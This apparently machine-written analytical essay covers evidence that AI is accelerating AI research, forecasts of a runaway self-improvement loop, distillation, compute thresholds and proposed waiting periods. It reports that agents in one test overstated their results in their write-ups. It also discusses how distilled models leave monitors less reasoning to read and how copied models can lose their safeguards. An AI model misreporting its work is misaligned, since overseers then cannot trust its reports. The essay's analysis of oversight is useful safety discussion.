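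The measure is also expensive once we count the training run that comes before it. Researchers save money by trying ideas on small models, but some ideas pay off only in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a network design saves about 10% of the computation in a small run and three quarters of it in a run 100,000 times larger. A system that tested only small models might discard that design. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks this problem probably slows automated research only slightly, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress.

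### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on models, computing and staffing. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

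The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models less to benchmarks.

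METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

If AI has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasoning. Models improve because companies use more compute and because they find methods that use it better. Suppose each used to supply half the progress. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the total:

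½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.

Finding methods takes both researchers and experiments. Suppose the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × compute for experiments).

With the same compute for experiments, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for two to three times as many discoveries, which would take four to nine times the labour. She raises her estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares this to a researcher who gets ten days of work out of each day, which is worth more than hiring nine colleagues. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times.

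Other figures show how heavily researchers now rely on AI. Patel reports that the top tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers increased their coding-agent use from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer of 2026. By Anthropic's count, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures measure AI use, so they can't show how much faster the research went.

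METR's doubling has at least two other possible explanations. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers would also give them more computers for experiments. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If labour and research compute both triple, progress triples, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR may have needed to correct for the extra compute, but Tadepalli infers that compute from Anthropic's incentives and has not measured it.

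In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes the more damaging suggestion that Anthropic's acceleration may simply be the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning arriving late. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025, so each company has sped up once. If so, Anthropic's acceleration would be the one-time gain that Gwern warned about, and AI systems doing research wouldn't be needed to explain it.

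METR saw evidence that might rule this out, but readers can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. He also notes that METR's team hadn't expected to find acceleration, which makes confirmation bias less likely.

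The acceleration is therefore fairly credible, but its proposed cause is much less so. The acceleration is also still weak evidence of broad gains, because METR measured progress on tasks with clear requirements. AI could double the pace of progress in programming and mathematics without helping at all with the work that Mazeika and colleagues left out of the Remote Labor Index.

### A break in OpenAI's loss curve

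In November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, proposing it as a shared measure for safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's own software. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

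The table's figures come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, each loss corresponds to a typical probability for the correct next token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
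| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began falling steadily with GPT-5.3. For most of that time, OpenAI's gains must have come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Most of the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 came within months, while the whole fall would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate. According to Pachocki, written reasoning doesn't lower a model's loss, so the recent fall shows an improvement in the model before any amplification.

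Gwern's theory would predict this if reasoning models had begun to write better training text for their successors. The distillation loop would then have reached pretraining, the stage that affects every field. But Pachocki doesn't attribute the break to such text in his case for the measure, and neither do Cotra and colleagues in their summary of the break. Pachocki does say that an avalanche of pretraining advances like the one in mathematics could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Since he places it in the future, he probably doesn't think it caused the break in early 2026.

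A more ordinary explanation comes from the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), who says in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of human research and then used computing power it already had, loss would fall sharply without any help from AI systems doing research. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks other explanations have to be more convincing than this one.

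Some of the break could also come from how it was measured. Ord suspects this, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The test material could matter too. If AI systems wrote some of OpenAI's code, models trained on similar output would predict it more easily, even if they were no better at anything else.

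It isn't clear how much the lower loss improves general ability. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports that two broad capability indexes show no matching break (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A better pretrained model that makes poor use of long reasoning might then score no higher than a weaker one that reasons well.

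### When agents work alone

Whereas METR studied people working with AI, Epoch AI tested whether AI could make a discovery on its own. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which agents had to match the improvement human researchers had made to a training method in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its mistakes.

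The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. They also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results can't show whether they would have invented it.

This is a problem for Patel's argument because the task had the features he considers important. The agents could measure their results and repeat their experiments, but they still found little. A good checker can identify the best of the ideas an agent tries, but the agent still has to come up with a good one.

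This test covered one discovery on a small budget, so it supports only limited conclusions. OpenAI's heaviest users each spend thousands of dollars a day on coding agents, and the company spent millions on the Navier–Stokes problem. With a thousand times the budget, the agents might have done much better, or they might have repeated the same poor ideas.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions with no published answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but the failures are consistent with Epoch AI's. The agents could build and run experiments but couldn't yet turn them into research that specialists would accept.

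These failures are compatible with METR's finding. Suppose AI does a share f of a researcher's work in almost no time and leaves the rest unchanged. The researcher then works

1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. If AI takes over 80% of the work, research goes five times as fast, and Cotra's tenfold gain would require 90%. In either case, people still supply the part that the agents in Epoch AI's test couldn't, and their speed limits the whole process.

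John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, describes this limit in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He says a model may write far more code than a person, but it doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive because its judgement is weak and it checks its own work poorly. Each new model removes some of these weaknesses and exposes others. In the same conversation, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, describes a future in which AI excels at everything people turn into a benchmark but never generalises well beyond it. He thinks this is unlikely, but if it happened, AI research would keep producing narrow gains indefinitely.

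### Four forecasts

Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project give their forecasts in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Paul Christiano gives his in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

| Forecaster | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil | 10–20% chance of a runaway software loop within three years; full automation around 2040 (median) | Too little evidence that better AI can keep accelerating research on the same chips |
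| Kokotajlo | Over 50% chance of superintelligence within a few years | AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027 |
| Christiano | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down | Automation is rapidly increasing the amount and quality of research labour |
| Patel | Superintelligence by 2030, possibly in 2027 | AI research is checkable, like mathematics, and its discoveries are general |

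The forecasts cover different events and periods, so they can only be compared roughly. Erdil's 10–20% over three years comes to about 3–7% a year if spread evenly, while Christiano gives 33% for the first year alone. Erdil still agrees with Kokotajlo that a 10–20% chance is high enough that a plan is needed.

They disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which better models do more research, which produces better models. Companies could run this loop on a fixed number of chips, but good ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI takes a year to double how efficiently those chips are used. Progress then speeds up only if the next doubling takes less than a year.

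| Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | Time for the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 20% less time | 4.5 years | Under 2 months |
| Takes the same time | 10 years | 1 year |
| Takes 20% more time | 26 years | 5 years |

Small differences in the strength of the loop therefore lead to very different forecasts, and the evidence can't yet settle which row is closest. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) finds strong evidence that a given improvement in models adds more research labour than he had expected. He learned much less about whether that labour will run short of computing for experiments. Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless, but compute could still cap progress at several times today's pace. METR saw no serious bottleneck in the next 12 months,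 though Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible ones. Davidson concludes that the loop could still prove strong or weak.

The forecasters also disagree about how soon faster research would fix AI's broader weaknesses. Kokotajlo expects AI's need for enormous amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once research is automated. A discovery that removed this need would apply to every job, including those where work is hard to check. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the online games store, in 2027, but doesn't expect full automation until around 2040. Patel would test how quickly a model learns a game it has never seen, because a company could beat every game on Steam by training on each one separately.

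## How large and how sudden would the jumps be, and what would follow?

Suppose AI can do 10% of the tasks in each of 500 occupations, and a new training method raises that to 60% wherever it works. If skill transferred completely, training in a few occupations would raise all 500 to 60% at once. If only the recipe transferred, developers would first have to build practice tasks and a checker for each occupation. If the method worked only in closed domains, it might help just five occupations. The table gives the average share of tasks AI could do in each case, assuming developers cover 50 occupations a year under recipe transfer.

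| Years after the discovery | Skill transfer | Recipe transfer only | Closed domains only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 60% | 15% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 60% | 35% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 60% | 10.5% |

Recipe transfer looks gradual here only because the table averages over occupations. AI's share of accountants' tasks would still jump from 10% to 60% within a year, and accountants could do little to predict the timing of that jump from the slow rise in the average.

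The pace depends on how fast developers can build checkers. By the earlier rough estimate, a leading company could afford simulated workplaces for all 500 occupations, so the main limit is probably how many people can design and check the tasks. If AI took over that work and a company covered every occupation in a year, outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had been trained on each occupation or had transferred skills from one to another.

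Transfer could also be partial. If untrained occupations got a fifth of the gain, the average would jump to 20% at once and then climb by four points a year.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, also allows that AI could become superhuman in closed domains like mathematics and programming but not everywhere. This could still have broad effects if AI research were among the areas where it became superhuman.

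### From $1,000 to $10 a task

Suppose an AI system needs $1,000 of reasoning to do a task that a person does equally well for $300. A laboratory can demonstrate the result, but hardly anyone will buy it. Then distillation cuts the cost of the reasoning to $10. A chart of the best score by any AI system would stay flat, but each task now saves the customer $290, and chips that could handle 10,000 such tasks a day can handle a million.

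Customers would switch at any price below $300, so even a steady decline in price can cause a sudden change in use. If the price fell five- to tenfold a year, as language model prices have, it would drop below $300 within six to nine months and reach $10 in two to three years.

The number of copies matters for safety as well as for business. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an essay written soon after OpenAI announced o3, argues that the developer of the first human-level AI is much less likely to run several hundred million copies on its training chips if each task costs about $3,000, as o3's hardest puzzles did. In a comment on the essay, Gwern objected that companies would train the results back into the model, so a better system might at first cost 100 times the usual amount to run, then ten times, then less than the original. If so, high prices would only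 delay the scenario.

Distillation might take many rounds, which would slow the spread. If each round takes a month and cuts the cost to a third, a starting cost of $1,000 falls to $333 after the first round, which is still too high, and to about $12 after the fourth.

Mistakes also cost money, as with the freelance projects. If a customer pays someone $50 to inspect each result and $300 to redo each failed task, the $10 system saves money only if it succeeds more than 20% of the time. This calculation leaves out mistakes the inspector misses, which could cost far more than the task itself.

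Firms also have to give the system access to their records and decide who is responsible for its errors, which may take longer than training it did. Physical work also limits the gains. A surveyor who spends 10 hours of a 40-hour job on site could finish at most four times as many jobs, even if AI did everything else instantly.

### How far ahead of schedule was Go?

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) concluded that hardware explained much of the lead of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui. With a single graphics chip, that version was at best slightly stronger than the leading earlier programs. More hardware raised its rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while one or two at Facebook were quickly improving a rival program with neural networks. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend and predicted superhuman Go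 in four years, which was only a year off.

AlphaGo Zero then went much further, and Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about the size of this jump in September 2021. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and that DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At that rate, the gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put DeepMind 11 years ahead of schedule. He attributed at least two of those 11 years to extra hardware during play, and noted that self-play tends to inflate rating gaps. Overall, he guessed that DeepMind was about ten years ahead.

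Yudkowsky distrusted the trend because he suspected that someone looking back could find a measure on which progress seemed smooth. He also doubted some of the ratings given to earlier programs. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. The oldest data are poor. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cites a warning from the Go programmer David Fotland that early programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

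Progress in chess is better documented. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from a Swedish association that tested chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The best program's rating never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress, and the one notable jump, in 2008, was worth four years. AlphaZero led Stockfish by only about 50 rating points, although DeepMind used the same method as in Go.

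This fits Christiano's explanation that large jumps mostly happen where few people have been trying. Programmers had put decades of hard work into chess and much less into Go. He therefore expects jumps to become rarer as companies spend more on AI. Yudkowsky thinks AI could break this pattern because a capable enough system could build its own economy without waiting for existing industries to adopt it.

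If Christiano is right, AI should get better at programming fairly smoothly from now on, because companies already invest so much in it. The biggest jumps should come in occupations for which nobody has yet built a training environment, and forecasters would have the least data on those occupations.

### Who would see it coming?

In Ord's analysis, the implications for governance depend on how companies use their extra inference compute. They can use it to answer each customer's question, or during training to produce a better model. The table contrasts these two extremes, though in practice companies do both.

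| | Spent on each answer | Spent during training |
|---|---|---|
| First highly capable systems | Expensive, with few copies | Potentially cheap, with many copies |
| Who can try them | Anyone who can pay | Only the company, until release |
| Value of a stolen model | Lower, because the thief must pay to run it | Higher, because it is cheap to run |
| Pace of progress | Limited by running costs | Could accelerate |

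If the first human-level systems cost more than human workers, safety researchers could study them and policymakers could see demonstrations before the systems changed the economy. Suppose a system costs $100,000 to do a task that a human does for $300. If its price fell at the same rate of fivefold to tenfold a year, the system would become competitive in about two and a half to three and a half years.

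That warning disappears if a company does the expensive work privately and releases only the distilled model. Ord expects the public and policymakers would then be less prepared, and the release would be more of a shock. He therefore favours requiring companies to disclose what their best systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

Companies hold back stronger models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. A forecast based only on released models therefore starts below the level companies have already reached.

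The law may not help much, because the EU's AI Act, according to Ord, requires oversight only when a company places a model on the European market. Anthropic has volunteered some information, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

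Outside evaluators can see more, but they can't always share it. For example, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, though METR kept the right to disclose when its findings depended on redacted information.

### Copying a model through its answers

Rivals can learn from a model without stealing it, by training their own model on its answers. DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1, using 800,000 examples to train smaller models.

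A company that distills an expensive ability into a cheap product also makes it much cheaper for rivals to catch up by copying it. Buying 800,000 examples would cost $800 million at $1,000 each, but $8 million at $10 each.

A company can hide part of what a rival would want to copy, as OpenAI did by not showing users o1's full reasoning. But the final answers are still useful training examples, especially for a rival building a model that answers without long reasoning.

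The surest way for a company to stop rivals from copying its best model by training on its answers is to keep the model private, but then the public knows less about it. If the company releases the model, a rival's copy may lack the original's safeguards, because the rival chooses which answers to train on and can leave out every refusal.

Although copying alone can't advance the frontier, it could quickly spread a jump from one company to its rivals.

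### Can training-compute thresholds still work?

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and California's safety law uses a threshold of 10^26. Such rules assume that training computation is a reasonable guide to what a model can do.

In the Forethought essay, Ord gives a rough rule for how inference compute weakens that link. Each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with

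10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8

operations, well above both thresholds. In practice, many methods stop improving long before they can use that much extra inference.

Better training methods are a more basic problem. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed these totals included reinforcement learning. Anthropic had seemed to expect higher totals. In early 2025, according to a note published by Willison (2025), it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger.

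backslashN considers Kaplan's statement very bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If frontier training needs less computation than people thought, a secret project could fit into a smaller, unmonitored cluster.

In a reply on the same page, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. He also argues that the important figure is the amount of computation the dangerous abilities require. For illustration, he supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are three times as efficient, so a similar model would now take 10^26. Another threefold improvement would put such a model well below California's threshold, though still above the EU's.

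Regulators could instead set thresholds based on what models can do when given a large inference budget. Ord says the EU's law would allow this but California's would not.

Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes data sharing but sees three problems with using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, companies can shift the number by changing how they train or test, and a limit could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

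Models with equal loss, such as GPT-4o and o3, can differ in capability, and a model with lower loss can even be less capable. Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's capability index. A company could therefore improve its models a great deal by running a distillation loop through reinforcement learning, without coming near a limit on loss.

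### Does good behaviour survive distillation?

Some good behaviour may depend on steps that distillation removes. For example, a medical system might calculate a dose twice and refer the case to a doctor if the results differ. A network trained on the system's final answers would learn the usual doses. In an unusual case that the original system would have referred to a doctor, the network might confidently give the wrong dose.

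Distillation can also make a model harder to supervise. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argues that written reasoning lets people see more of how a model reaches its answers, although the text isn't always an accurate account. If a distilled model answers immediately, a monitor has only the answer to read.

Training can damage behaviour that nobody meant to change. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-32B on its own answers, the model became worse at following instructions. Small losses like this could build up over many rounds of training. If each round made a model mishandle 2% of the situations it had handled well, it would mishandle 18% of situations after 10 rounds and 64% after 50.

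Christiano hoped that amplification would repair such damage. Giving a model more time to think, or having it work with several copies of itself under a person's supervision, may expose faults in its quick answers. If this process corrected three quarters of the bad behaviour before each new round of distillation, the share of mishandled situations would level off at just under 3%, however many rounds followed. Distillation can therefore be imperfect, as long as the next round of amplification can correct its errors.

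AlphaGo Zero had this kind of correction built in. If its network overrated a bad position, the search would steer towards it, but the program would then lose games from there and training would lower the estimate. A legal or medical model has no final score to reveal such a mistake. If the amplified model makes the same mistake, longer reasoning may only produce better arguments for it, and the next round of training will reinforce those arguments.

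The hope therefore depends on amplification improving the model's judgement along with its ability. Developers can't confirm this from rising scores, because a model can become more capable while its behaviour gets worse. They would have to test behaviour separately after each round, using situations kept out of training.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Rounds can follow one another only as fast as developers allow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on companies to slow improvements in AI so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law under which a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait.

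If every round of a loop had to wait 60 days, a company could complete at most six rounds a year, or four with a 90-day wait. But the effect depends on what counts as a significantly more capable model. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 small steps, none of which would have qualified on its own. A company that improved its model a little every week could argue that it never had to wait.

Anthropic has begun a smaller version as an experiment. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on improving AI. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

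In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), Kokotajlo's colleague at the AI Futures Project, estimates how much time such waits would gain. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. In those for the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
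|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In Lifland's model, the six-week pretraining delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

He supports the waiting period but considers it far too short. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate the agreement.

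Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects to the 14-day wait in particular. He supposes that AI goes through six more generations once it begins to improve itself rapidly, in which case the waits would add only 84 days. He compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop.

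Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He calls six weeks a substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that Anthropic helps create this pressure. The company tries to lead so that others will copy its safety practices, but its lead also gives them a reason to race. A law would at least make Anthropic's American rivals wait too. It wouldn't bind companies in China, which is why Lifland puts an international agreement first.
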